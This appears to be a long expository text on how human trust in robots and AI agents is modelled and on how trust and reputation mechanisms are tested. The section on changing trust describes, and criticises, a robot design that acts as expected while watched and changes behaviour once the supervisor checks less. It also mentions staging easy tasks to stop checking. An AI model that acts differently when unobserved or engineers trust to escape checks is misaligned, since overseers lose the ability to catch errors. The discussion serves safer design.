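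Choices to delegate are a third kind of evidence of trust. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2020) asked people online whether they would hand control to a simulated drone, and found that overall trust was strongly correlated with people's estimates of the drone's capability and intentions. For software agents, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, suggest looking at whether a user lets an agent prepare material, suggest a change or make the change without asking. If a developer who used to let an agent edit test code starts reviewing those edits, her trust has probably fallen.

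### One failure after two successes

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) predicts a person's trust with a version of the beta formula. Predicted trust is α / (α + β), where α rises by a fixed amount after each success and β rises by a fixed amount after each failure. These amounts differ from person to person, and for most people the amount for failure is larger.

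Guo and Yang use gains of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure in an illustration. Suppose a person with those gains starts with α at 60 and β at 40:

| Event | α | β | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Success | 80 | 40 | 0.67 |
| Success | 100 | 40 | 0.71 |
| Failure | 100 | 90 | 0.53 |
| Success | 120 | 90 | 0.57 |

The failure outweighs the two successes before it, though it would matter much less after a long record, as with the taxi's counts.

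With these gains, trust in a drone that is right 90% of the time eventually settles at 0.78. If the person uses that figure to decide when to check the drone, she will check too often, no matter how long she works with it. Equal gains would bring her trust to 0.90. So a designer shouldn't assume that experience alone will calibrate people's trust.

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who rated their trust after each of 100 trials working with four simulated drones. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.139 for OPTIMo. The comparison is unfair to OPTIMo, because Guo and Yang removed the interventions from its inputs so that all the models used the same data. Their own model also needs regular ratings, and its error rose from 0.059 with a rating every two trials to 0.085 with one every 25.

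The model fitted most people well, but some people's trust swung up and down unpredictably, and four people reported almost no trust whatever the drones did. Seeing the drones succeed more often won't calibrate the trust of someone in that last group. The model also assumes that the robot's ability stays constant and that each task either succeeds or fails. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) relaxes the success-or-failure assumption by updating trust at every step of a task with a continuous measure of performance.

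### The order of experiences

Guo and Yang's model gives the same final estimate whatever order the successes and failures come in. But Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024) found in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* that order matters when people work with several agents. They had 80 people search a hidden grid for odd circles, each alongside an agent that reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the ones it had found. The agents swept in rows, wandered at random or went straight to each target. One group worked with agents whose ability varied from round to round, and the other with agents whose ability stayed the same for 21 rounds at a time while their search strategies varied.

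A model that used only the current agent's ability predicted trust with an error of 0.097 for the group with mixed abilities and 0.062 for the other. Adding information from earlier rounds cut the errors to 0.067 and 0.048. But a model fitted to one group was little use for the other. It lowered the mixed group's error only from 0.097 to 0.094, and raised the other group's from 0.062 to 0.067. A company therefore can't work out a supervisor's trust in a fleet from its current performance alone, or safely reuse a model fitted to supervisors with a different sequence of experiences.

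Dekarske and colleagues also suspect that asking people about trust makes them more critical of the agent, which is another reason to ask rarely.

### When supervisor and machine seldom communicate

A remote supervisor may get updates from a machine only when something changes. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) designed a model of trust for this situation. They had 51 people supervise a simulated swarm of robots searching for 30 survivors. The supervisor could spread the swarm out to search faster or draw it together to detect survivors better. The model received a new reading only when the swarm's progress or the supervisor's setting had changed noticeably. People reported rises and falls in their trust in steps of five percentage points. If they had reported nothing for 45 seconds, the simulation paused and prompted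 them for a report.

The model uses one rule when the swarm does better than its longer record suggests and another when it does worse, so trust can rise and fall at different speeds. Williams and colleagues sorted people into three groups. About 59% were "ambivalent", with fairly similar speeds in both directions. Another 33% were "pessimistic", quick to lose trust and slow to regain it, and 8% were "optimistic", with the opposite pattern. (These percentages fit 49 people rather than 51, which would put only four in the optimistic group.)

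The largest prediction error was lower with a separate model for each group than with one model for everybody. For the pessimistic and optimistic groups, it was even lower than with a model for each person, probably because a single training session gave too little data about one individual. A machine could therefore assign a new supervisor to a group after a few reports and ask her for them less often after that. Williams and colleagues have not yet tested this in live use.

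### Several people and several robots

In a team, people also form opinions of robots they have never worked with. *TIP* (trust inference and propagation; Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) extends the earlier model to cover these opinions.

For direct experience, a person's α and β grow in proportion to the robot's successes and failures in a session. For second-hand experience, suppose Ana hears how much her colleague Ben trusts drone A. She compares his rating with her own:

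- If Ben's is higher, her α grows by a personal gain × her trust in Ben × the difference.
- If Ben's is lower, her β grows by a second personal gain × her trust in Ben × the difference.

Suppose Ana's α is 6 and her β is 4, so her trust in the drone is 0.60. Ben reports 0.90, which is 0.3 higher. Her trust in Ben is 0.80 and her gain is 10, so her α grows by 10 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 2.4, and her trust in the drone rises to 0.68. If Ben repeats his 0.90 the next day without having flown the drone again, her trust rises to 0.72. People may well behave this way, but the rule counts the same evidence twice, so a machine shouldn't use it for its own estimates.

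Guo and colleagues tested the model on 15 pairs of people who looked for threats in simulated scenes. One drone was 90% accurate and the other 60%. In each of 15 sessions, each person worked with a randomly chosen drone and rated it. The partners then exchanged ratings, and each rated the other drone and the other person. The model's error was 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one. Without second-hand experience, the errors were 0.085 and 0.107.

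The improvement is probably real, but these figures may overstate it. Guo and colleagues measured the model's error on the same ratings they had fitted it to, and the full model has six adjustable numbers for each person and drone, while the simpler one has four. They also assumed that people report their trust truthfully, and encouraged this by paying bonuses for the pair's joint performance. In a control room, one operator's unfounded distrust could spread to colleagues in the same way as Ben's good opinion. A shared log of what each drone did would help them check whether the distrust was justified.

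### When the machine judges the person

Most of this research examines how people judge machines. *Toward Mutual Trust Modeling in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) points out that a robot also needs to estimate how trustworthy its human partner is, because unconditional trust can harm safety and checking everything the person does slows the work. Hannum, Li and Wang (2020), in *Trust or Not*, developed a computational model of a robot's trust in a person and noted that researchers had seldom explored the question.

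The simplest method is to count the person's good and bad cases for each kind of task, just as the taxi counts the van's. A system can then give the task to the person when:

(person's reliability − agent's reliability) × loss from an error > cost of the person's time

The table applies this rule to a programmer and a coding agent.

| Task | Person | Agent | Loss from an error | Average saving if the person does it | Cost of her time |
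|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct spelling | 0.99 | 0.98 | £5 | £0.05 | £2 |
| Migrate a database | 0.95 | 0.78 | £2,000 | £340 | £60 |
| Write tests | 0.90 | 0.97 | £100 | −£7 | £20 |

She should do the migration and leave the other two to the agent, although spelling is the task at which she is most reliable.

A score of 0.95 on her record could come from 18 migrations without a failure, which is only enough to show with 95% confidence that her reliability is at least about 0.85. If the company gives her the hardest cases, her record will look worse than the agent's even if she is better at every kind of case. Assigning a few tasks at random would allow a fair comparison. Her reliability also depends on how much time she has, so a record from quiet days is weak evidence of how she will do on a day with a long queue.

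A person's trust in a machine affects what she does. A distrustful supervisor, for instance, may take over a task that a robot could have finished. *When To Seek Help* (2024) argues that a robot's plans should include a model of this effect.

Some decisions belong to a person whatever the estimates of reliability are. Webb and Hunt give the example of a robot that must either keep watching a building, as its mission requires, or help a civilian leave. They think the robot should pass that choice to a human teammate, because it depends on values that people are responsible for.

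### Quiz teams with AI members

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) examines how well people decide when to rely on AI. In two quiz tournaments, 23 experienced players formed nine teams and picked AI teammates from 16 systems with uninformative nicknames.

On some questions, the first player to buzz answered for the team, and a wrong answer could lose points. A team could mute an AI beforehand, so leaving it on meant delegating without seeing its answer. One AI buzzed early with "Willy Wonka", at 90% confidence, when the answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. On other questions, the team answered first, then saw two AIs' answers, confidence and explanations before choosing a final answer.

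Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have with the AIs always on. But teams chose the best moment to mute only 9% of the time. In 73% of cases they muted too late, after the AI may already have lost them points. In 18% they muted too early, by almost ten questions on average.

On the questions with suggestions, the teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. A randomly chosen AI was right 59.4% of the time. Teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of cases when their first answer was wrong, and switched to a wrong AI answer in 1.7% when their first answer was right. The published abstract by Gor and colleagues gives these rates as 3.7% and 1.5%.

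These averages are low, but errors were more common when an AI supported a wrong answer. Under-reliance rose to 64.5% (60.7% in the published abstract) when one AI agreed with the team's wrong answer, and over-reliance rose above 10% when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer. People treated agreement as confirmation, which is risky when AI systems share training data and blind spots. The players were also experts at a game they enjoyed and had two AIs to compare, so a tired supervisor with one AI may well do worse.

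### Explanations, confidence figures and track records

Displayed confidence helped teams least. Gor and colleagues used videos of the matches to identify what teams cited when they revised an answer. Teams that relied on confidence were right only 52.3% of the time, mainly because the AIs' confidence scores weren't comparable. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine, one AI wrongly answered carbon with 93% confidence, while another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. A designer who displays confidence scores from several models should first calibrate them all on the same questions.

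In a study by Gor and colleagues, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. But people also favoured explanations that contained quotations or repeated the question's wording, even though coherent reasoning and a proper understanding of the question were the best signs of a correct answer. A persuasive explanation can therefore increase over-reliance. The researchers didn't vary the explanations or confidence figures at random, so better systems may simply have produced better explanations.

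Experience with the AIs seems the most promising remedy. When the AIs disagreed, teams picked the right answer 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% by the end. Gor and colleagues recommend showing people where each AI has succeeded and failed, by topic, as they work. They didn't test such a display, and players rarely cited an AI's reputation as the reason for their choice. The display may also affect people differently, since a pessimistic supervisor is likely to give a single failure more weight than an optimistic one would.

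Any remedy should make disagreement easy to notice. An interface could hide the AIs' answers until the person has given her own, as the tournament did, and then highlight any that contradict hers before showing the ones that agree.

### Human ratings as evidence

Machines can also use people's opinions to judge each other's reliability. An agent that needs its code reviewed might choose a reviewer based on how often users approved that reviewer's work, kept its suggestions or overruled it.

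People's choices between AIs can reflect how well the AIs perform. Before each round of the quiz tournaments, the teams took turns picking AIs. Gor and colleagues turned these picks into Elo ratings, a chess method that estimates strength from one-on-one results. At the in-person tournament, the ratings correlated at 0.76 with the points the AIs earned. Online, the correlation was 0.57, which could be due to chance with only eight systems.

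Like FIRE's scores, such ratings can rank agents but can't show whether one meets a required reliability, because people who weigh failures heavily rate every agent too low. If different people rate two agents, even the ranking can be wrong, because a harsh rater may score the better agent lower than a lenient rater scores the worse one. To avoid this, a system can compare only agents rated by the same person, or learn each person's habits from their ratings of agents whose reliability is known, much as TRAVOS weighs a source by its past accuracy.

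Sparse feedback is also biased, because people are more likely to report a problem than a success. Suppose an agent completes 900 of 1,000 tasks correctly, and users report half the failures but only 5% of the successes. The system receives 50 complaints and 45 approvals, so the agent appears to be 47% reliable. If the company instead asks users about 100 tasks chosen at random, it should get about 90 approvals and 10 complaints. That is only five more ratings, and the result is close to the agent's true success rate of 90%. A system also shouldn't count silence as approval, since many users never check the result.

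People may also lose trust in an agent for reasons other than mistakes. Oh and colleagues showed 30 people scenarios in which an agent's work was correct but it acted with more or less independence than the user wanted. A single such case sharply reduced trust, and returning to the preferred behaviour didn't always restore it. A company can distinguish mistakes from mismatched independence by asking separately whether the result was right and whether the agent acted as independently as the user wanted.

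Language models are a poor substitute for the missing human ratings. Oh and colleagues tested 23 combinations of a model and its supporting software with simulated users. The language-model judges based their trust scores mostly on how well the agent had done the task, and the scores changed little when the agent ignored how independently the user wanted it to work.

### Whether a machine should try to change someone's trust

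If trust decides which agent gets the work, its developer can profit from raising people's trust without making the agent any more reliable.

There are good reasons to let a machine influence how much people trust it. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The More You Know*, point out that distrustful drivers may keep control even when the automation would drive more safely. Over-reliance can be just as dangerous. The survey *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) describes a model that lets a robot raise a person's trust when they rely on it too little and lower it when they rely on it too much. A machine influences trust anyway, since every success, failure and warning changes what people think of it.

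In Zahedi and Sreedharan's design, a robot follows plans that its supervisor expects while her trust is low, even if they take more effort. As her trust rises, she watches less, and the robot can switch to more efficient plans that might have surprised her. This saves work if the robot understands its task correctly, which Zahedi and Sreedharan assume. If it doesn't, the design is dangerous, because the supervisor came to trust the robot by seeing it follow plans she expected, and she is watching less just as it begins to do things she has never seen it do.

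Webb and Hunt propose keeping trust "good enough" for the task. A robot can try to raise people's trust, lower it when its abilities no longer suit the task, or give people more control so that the task requires less trust. Giving people more control is the safest option when nobody knows whether the person or the robot is right, because it doesn't depend on changing the person's mind.

A reasonable rule is that a machine may change someone's trust only by giving her accurate, relevant information, such as its record on this kind of task, the conditions it handles badly, or a warning that its sensors give conflicting readings. It shouldn't choose easy tasks to impress her, imitate her personality or hide a failure. One useful test is whether the method would still work if she knew its purpose. This test rules out staging a run of easy tasks to make her stop checking, but allows showing her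 a track record.

A robot that aims for a particular level of trust needs an estimate of its own reliability, and if that estimate is too high, it will lead a rightly cautious supervisor to trust it too much. The estimate should therefore come from tests by someone who doesn't profit from greater use of the robot. The supervisor should also keep making a few random checks, however much she trusts the robot, so that her trust still depends partly on evidence it didn't select.

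## Testing whether the trust mechanism works

Tests of a trust mechanism should check its estimates and its decisions separately, because either can be good when the other is bad. The negotiating agents that identified the saboteur but lost the deal had good estimates and used them badly. A taxi that slows down for everyone will rarely crash, even if its trust estimates are worthless.

### Calibration and the Brier score

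To check calibration, the tester collects all the meetings in which the taxi's estimate was about 0.9 and counts how many of the vans stopped. If the taxi is well calibrated, the vans will usually stop in 84 to 96 out of 100 such meetings, so 87 stops would be no cause for concern.

The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the van stops and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The score penalises both poor calibration and a failure to tell good vans from bad ones.

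| Meeting | Taxi's estimate | Outcome | Gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Average | | | | 0.222 |

Answering 0.5 every time would score 0.25, and always answering 0.6, the share of vans that stopped, would score 0.24, so these estimates are only slightly better than a constant. Nearly three quarters of the total comes from the fifth meeting, where the taxi gave a high probability to the wrong outcome.

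The Brier score separates good estimates from bad ones poorly when failures are very rare. If a fleet's true reliability is 0.999, a taxi that estimates 0.99 expects ten times as many failures as occur on average, yet its average score is 0.00108, compared with 0.00100 for the correct estimate. The logarithmic score separates them better. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the taxi gave to the actual outcome, and it averages 0.0146 for the wrong estimate and 0.0079 for the correct one.

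### Whether decisions improve

Four measurements cover most of what can go wrong with the decisions:

- **Harm:** collisions and near misses.
- **Delay:** the average, and also the longest waits.
- **Wrongly excluded agents:** the share of good agents that the mechanism shuts out, and how long they stay out.
- **Time to detect a change:** the number of meetings between an agent's turning bad and the trustor's treating it differently. The tester should report false alarms alongside this, because an alarm that goes off constantly is also very quick.

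Near misses are worth counting because collisions are few. In *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, a simulation without attacks had 66 collisions. When attackers misreported their vehicles' dimensions, there were again 66 collisions, but near misses, in which two vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of colliding, rose from 794 to 861. Each case was run only once, so that rise could be due to chance. When attackers misreported speed, collisions rose to 105, an increase that is much harder to attribute to chance.

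A mechanism's gains also depend on the rule that turns trust into action. Jelenc, Hermoso and colleagues (2013), in *Decision making matters*, tested five trust models with two such rules and found that the choice of rule affected how well the models performed. In one of their examples, an agent tries five providers of very different quality in turn. After the fifth, it ranks them perfectly, but it has gained only about half of what it could have by always using the best. A tester who looked only at the gains would underrate the agent's trust estimates. Jelenc and colleagues recommend giving every model the same experiences and scoring the estimates directly.

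### What to compare the mechanism with

Suppose a taxi makes 1,000 crossings, 900 of them with vans whose reliability is 0.999 and 100 with vans whose reliability is 0.9. With a normal approach, the taxi loses one second, and every broken promise leads to a near miss. With a cautious approach, it loses four seconds but avoids 90% of the near misses. The trust mechanism correctly flags 80 of the 100 less reliable vans and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 more reliable ones.

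| Policy | Near misses | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| No trust estimate, normal approach to all | 10.9 | 1.0 s |
| Equal caution toward everyone | 1.1 | 4.0 s |
| Caution toward 125 vans chosen at random | 9.7 | 1.4 s |
| Caution toward the 125 vans the mechanism picked | 3.7 | 1.4 s |
| Perfect knowledge of reliability | 1.9 | 1.3 s |

The comparison with no trust estimate shows whether the whole system does any good, but not whether trust is the reason, because the system may simply be more careful. The tester therefore also needs a comparison that applies equal caution toward everyone. Caution alone can work well, as when AIM-Trust's large buffers prevented every collision. Here, equal caution prevents more near misses than the trust mechanism but nearly triples the delay. The random choice uses exactly as much caution as the mechanism does, so the drop in near misses from 9.7 to 3.7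 comes from telling the vans apart.

Perfect knowledge shows how much room for improvement is left. Feng and colleagues included a version of this in their tests of Σ-Mem. Picking a peer at random would have scored 54.9%, and always picking the best peer for each group of questions would have scored 60.8%. Choosing by Σ-Mem's record scored 60.7%, so a better record could hardly have helped that way of choosing. (Weighted voting got slightly above 60.8%, which is possible because it combines several peers' answers.)

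Testers should also run the mechanism without attackers. In Zhang and colleagues' runs without dishonest agents, a plain equal vote was the best of the seven alternatives to MiniRep on three of four measures, and it also beat MiniRep on two of those. As a control, testers can scramble the trust estimates, or reverse the agents' roles as in the swapped-peer test. If performance hardly changes, the system wasn't using the estimates.

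### When most flagged agents are good

Suppose 1% of 10,000 agents are bad, and a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Bad agents | Good agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

Only 95 of the 590 flagged agents, or about 16%, are bad. The detector catches nearly all the bad agents and wrongly flags only a small share of the good ones, but there are far more good agents to begin with.

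Excluding every flagged agent would therefore shut out 495 good agents to stop 95 bad ones. A flag is better used to trigger a minor, temporary measure, such as a slower approach or a lower spending limit. The designer can then run a second check on only the flagged agents. If this check has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first, about 115 agents will remain flagged, 78% of them bad, and about five more bad agents will get through.

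Appeals need staff to review them. If all 590 agents appealed after the first check and each case took 20 minutes, reviewers would need almost 200 hours, and 84% of the appeals would be justified. After the second check, reviewing the appeals would take about 38 hours. Reviewers also need evidence that didn't come from the detector. An excluded agent can't work to produce that evidence, so the designer should offer it supervised trials.

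Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, does not reveal the problem. This detector is 95% accurate, but a detector that never flags anything would be 99% accurate. *VeReMi* (Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl, 2018) recommends reporting precision and recall instead. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are bad (16% here), and *recall* is the share of bad cases that the detector flags (95%).

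### Stress tests

Designers have often tested trust systems against very simple opponents. Kerr and Cohen (2009) point out in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* that the usual simulated cheater either behaves the same way throughout or cheats at random. They built sellers that planned their cheating and tested them against several published systems, including the beta method and TRAVOS. The sellers could cheat successfully without knowing which system the market used.

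Some of the weaknesses they describe need no technical skill to exploit. In their simulated market, buyers found out 14 days after paying whether a seller had cheated them. A seller with 20 sales a day could therefore cheat 280 buyers before the first complaint arrived, no matter how well the formula processed complaints. A seller who plans to leave the market also has no reason to care about complaints.

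*A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru) classifies attacks by the part of the system they target, which is a good way to look for gaps in a test plan. The plan should also include ordinary breakdowns.

| Stress test | How to run it | Symptom to look for |
|---|---|---|
| A good agent turns bad | Change its behaviour after a long clean record, with realistic delays in feedback | Heavy losses before the estimate falls |
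| A coordinated group of raters | Raise the group's size step by step, and try both praise and slander | An agent's score moves although its behaviour hasn't changed |
| Many newcomers | Mix honest newcomers with cheats returning under new names | Cheats come back with better scores than they left with, or honest newcomers never get enough work to build a record |
| Lost messages | Drop messages at random, then in long gaps | The trustor counts silence as a broken promise, or acts on an old message |
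| A software update | Release one harmless update and one harmful one | The old record protects the harmful version, or the harmless one loses its whole record |
| A burst of questions to human staff | Have most agents ask at once | The queue keeps growing, agents block one another, or staff approve without looking |

The update test needs both versions because a system that erased every record after every update would pass the version with the harmful update. The burst test should involve real staff where possible, since a simulated assistant that always takes 30 seconds doesn't show the effects of fatigue.

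### The Agent Reputation and Trust competition

When researchers design both a trust mechanism and its test, their mechanism tends to outperform the others. Jelenc and colleagues observe that such tests naturally emphasise the new mechanism's strengths. In the 2000s, researchers tried to solve this bias with a shared contest, the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) competition.

Each entrant's agent appraised paintings for simulated clients. No agent knew every artistic period well, so agents bought opinions from their competitors, who could lie. Agents also asked others about those competitors' reputations. Accurate appraisals brought in more clients, and the agent that earned the most won.

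This gave different teams a common game with a clear winner, but earnings depended on the whole agent, including how it spent its money. Kerr and Cohen found ART unsuitable for their attacks for two further reasons. Every agent was both a buyer and a seller, which made it hard to isolate the effect of one selling strategy. All transactions also had the same price, so no agent could build a reputation on small sales and then cheat on a large one.

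### VeReMi and its successors

VeReMi, the Vehicular Reference Misbehavior Dataset, is the best-known shared test for detecting false vehicle messages. Van der Heijden and colleagues ran 225 simulations of traffic in Luxembourg, each lasting 100 seconds and including between 35 and 519 vehicles. Attackers made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the vehicles and reported a fixed position, a position with a constant offset, one of two kinds of random position, or a gradual stop that never happened. The dataset contains the messages each vehicle received and a separate file with the ground truth.

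The four simple checks tested did poorly against very different attacks. One flagged vehicles that moved too little between messages. A vehicle that adds the same error to every position it reports still appears to move normally, so in dense traffic where 30% of the vehicles were attackers, the check's precision against this attack was 0.3, no better than flagging vehicles at random.

Van der Heijden and colleagues acknowledged that VeReMi can't directly test trust over time without major changes. Its attacks all involve false positions, with one type of attack in each simulation. *VeReMi Extension* (Kamel, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) added sensor errors, pseudonym changes and more attacks. The added attacks include replayed messages and Sybil identities, according to VeReMi's *Datasets*.

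Later users had to do some of the preparation themselves. *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024) describes VeReMi data with 19 attack types and no labels, so its researchers labelled each message by comparing it with the truth file. *VeReMi_Extension*, a merged and labelled version, has about 3.2 million entries, of which 59% are normal. When teams prepare the same data differently, their scores are hard to compare.

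*VeReMi NextGen* (Hermann, Remmers and colleagues, 2026) fixes several of these problems. Its data include labels, 15 attack types, three driving styles, and city and motorway traffic in Ingolstadt. Training and test data come from different areas, so a detector can't succeed by memorising the roads. However, the new version leaves out signal strength, so researchers can't use it to test the signal-strength check. It also labels a message as false only if the error is large enough, so small lies count as honest.

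All these datasets contain far more attackers than a road is likely to. *Privacy-Preserving Intrusion Detection in Software-defined VANET using Federated Learning with BERT* (2024) resampled VeReMi so that about three quarters of the entries were attacks. With the same error rates, the detector that had 16% precision in the earlier example would have 98% precision on that mixture and 83% at NextGen's attacker share of 20%.

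### From simulation to roads and markets

Recorded data doesn't show how vehicles would react to a false message. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* simulates these reactions. In one simulation, a stationary car reported a speed of 46 metres per second, and the car behind accelerated and hit it about two seconds later. In another, a false report made car A move off. A then truthfully reported its movement, and car B responded by moving off too. A detector that examined only B's messages would have found nothing false.

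A simulation in which vehicles react to messages can still be too unrealistic to predict a crash rate, though it can be used to compare attacks. The 66 collisions without any attack happened among 1,870 vehicles in one hour. That is far more than on a real road, partly because the researchers had switched off a standard safe-speed check while vehicles followed the messages.

Real messages are useful for measuring false alarms. *CAMASA* (2026) provides messages from a vehicle test district in Italy and links those that the same vehicle sent under different pseudonyms. If a detector flags many ordinary vehicles in this data, a good score on simulated attacks is little reason to trust it.

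Markets differ from simulations in other ways. In Kerr and Cohen's simulations, every buyer reported honestly to every other buyer, which gave the trust systems the best possible conditions. On ERC-8004, almost no feedback came with proof that the reviewer had paid for anything. Real cheats can also study a published mechanism for months and change their tactics.

A staged deployment can test the mechanism without relying on it too soon:

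1. The taxi computes trust estimates but doesn't act on them, and logs what it would have done.
2. Low estimates make it more cautious, while high ones change nothing.
3. High estimates reduce its caution on a few routes. It handles a random share of crossings the old way, for comparison.
4. The company adds routes if near misses stay level, and goes back a stage if they rise.

For each meeting, the taxi should record its estimate and uncertainty, both vehicles' software versions, what the van reported, what the taxi's own sensors measured, what the taxi did, and how it turned out. It should also record the closest approach, the delay, and how long any question to staff went unanswered. Reported and measured values should stay in separate fields, so that an investigator can later tell whether the van's report was false or the taxi responded badly to a true one. The log should mark meetings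 in which the taxi let the van go first, so that nobody counts them for or against the van.

Near misses are the only harm frequent enough to guide the early stages. To have a good chance of detecting a drop from ten near misses per 1,000 crossings to five, the company needs about 4,700 crossings with the mechanism and as many without it. To detect a halving of a crash rate of one in a million crossings, it needs about 47 million of each. Until it has that many, the company is assuming that fewer near misses will mean fewer crashes.

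### A checklist for published claims

- Does the study score the estimates separately from the decisions?
- Did the mechanism beat equal caution toward everyone, or only a system that took no precautions?
- How close did it come to perfect knowledge?
- What share of the agents were bad, and what would the precision be at a realistic share?
- Does the study report delay and wrongly excluded agents as well as harm?
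- Could the attackers adapt, return under new names and work together?
- Could the other agents react, or did the researchers replay recorded messages?
- How many independent runs were there, and is the improvement larger than the variation between them?
- Has anyone other than the designers chosen the tests?
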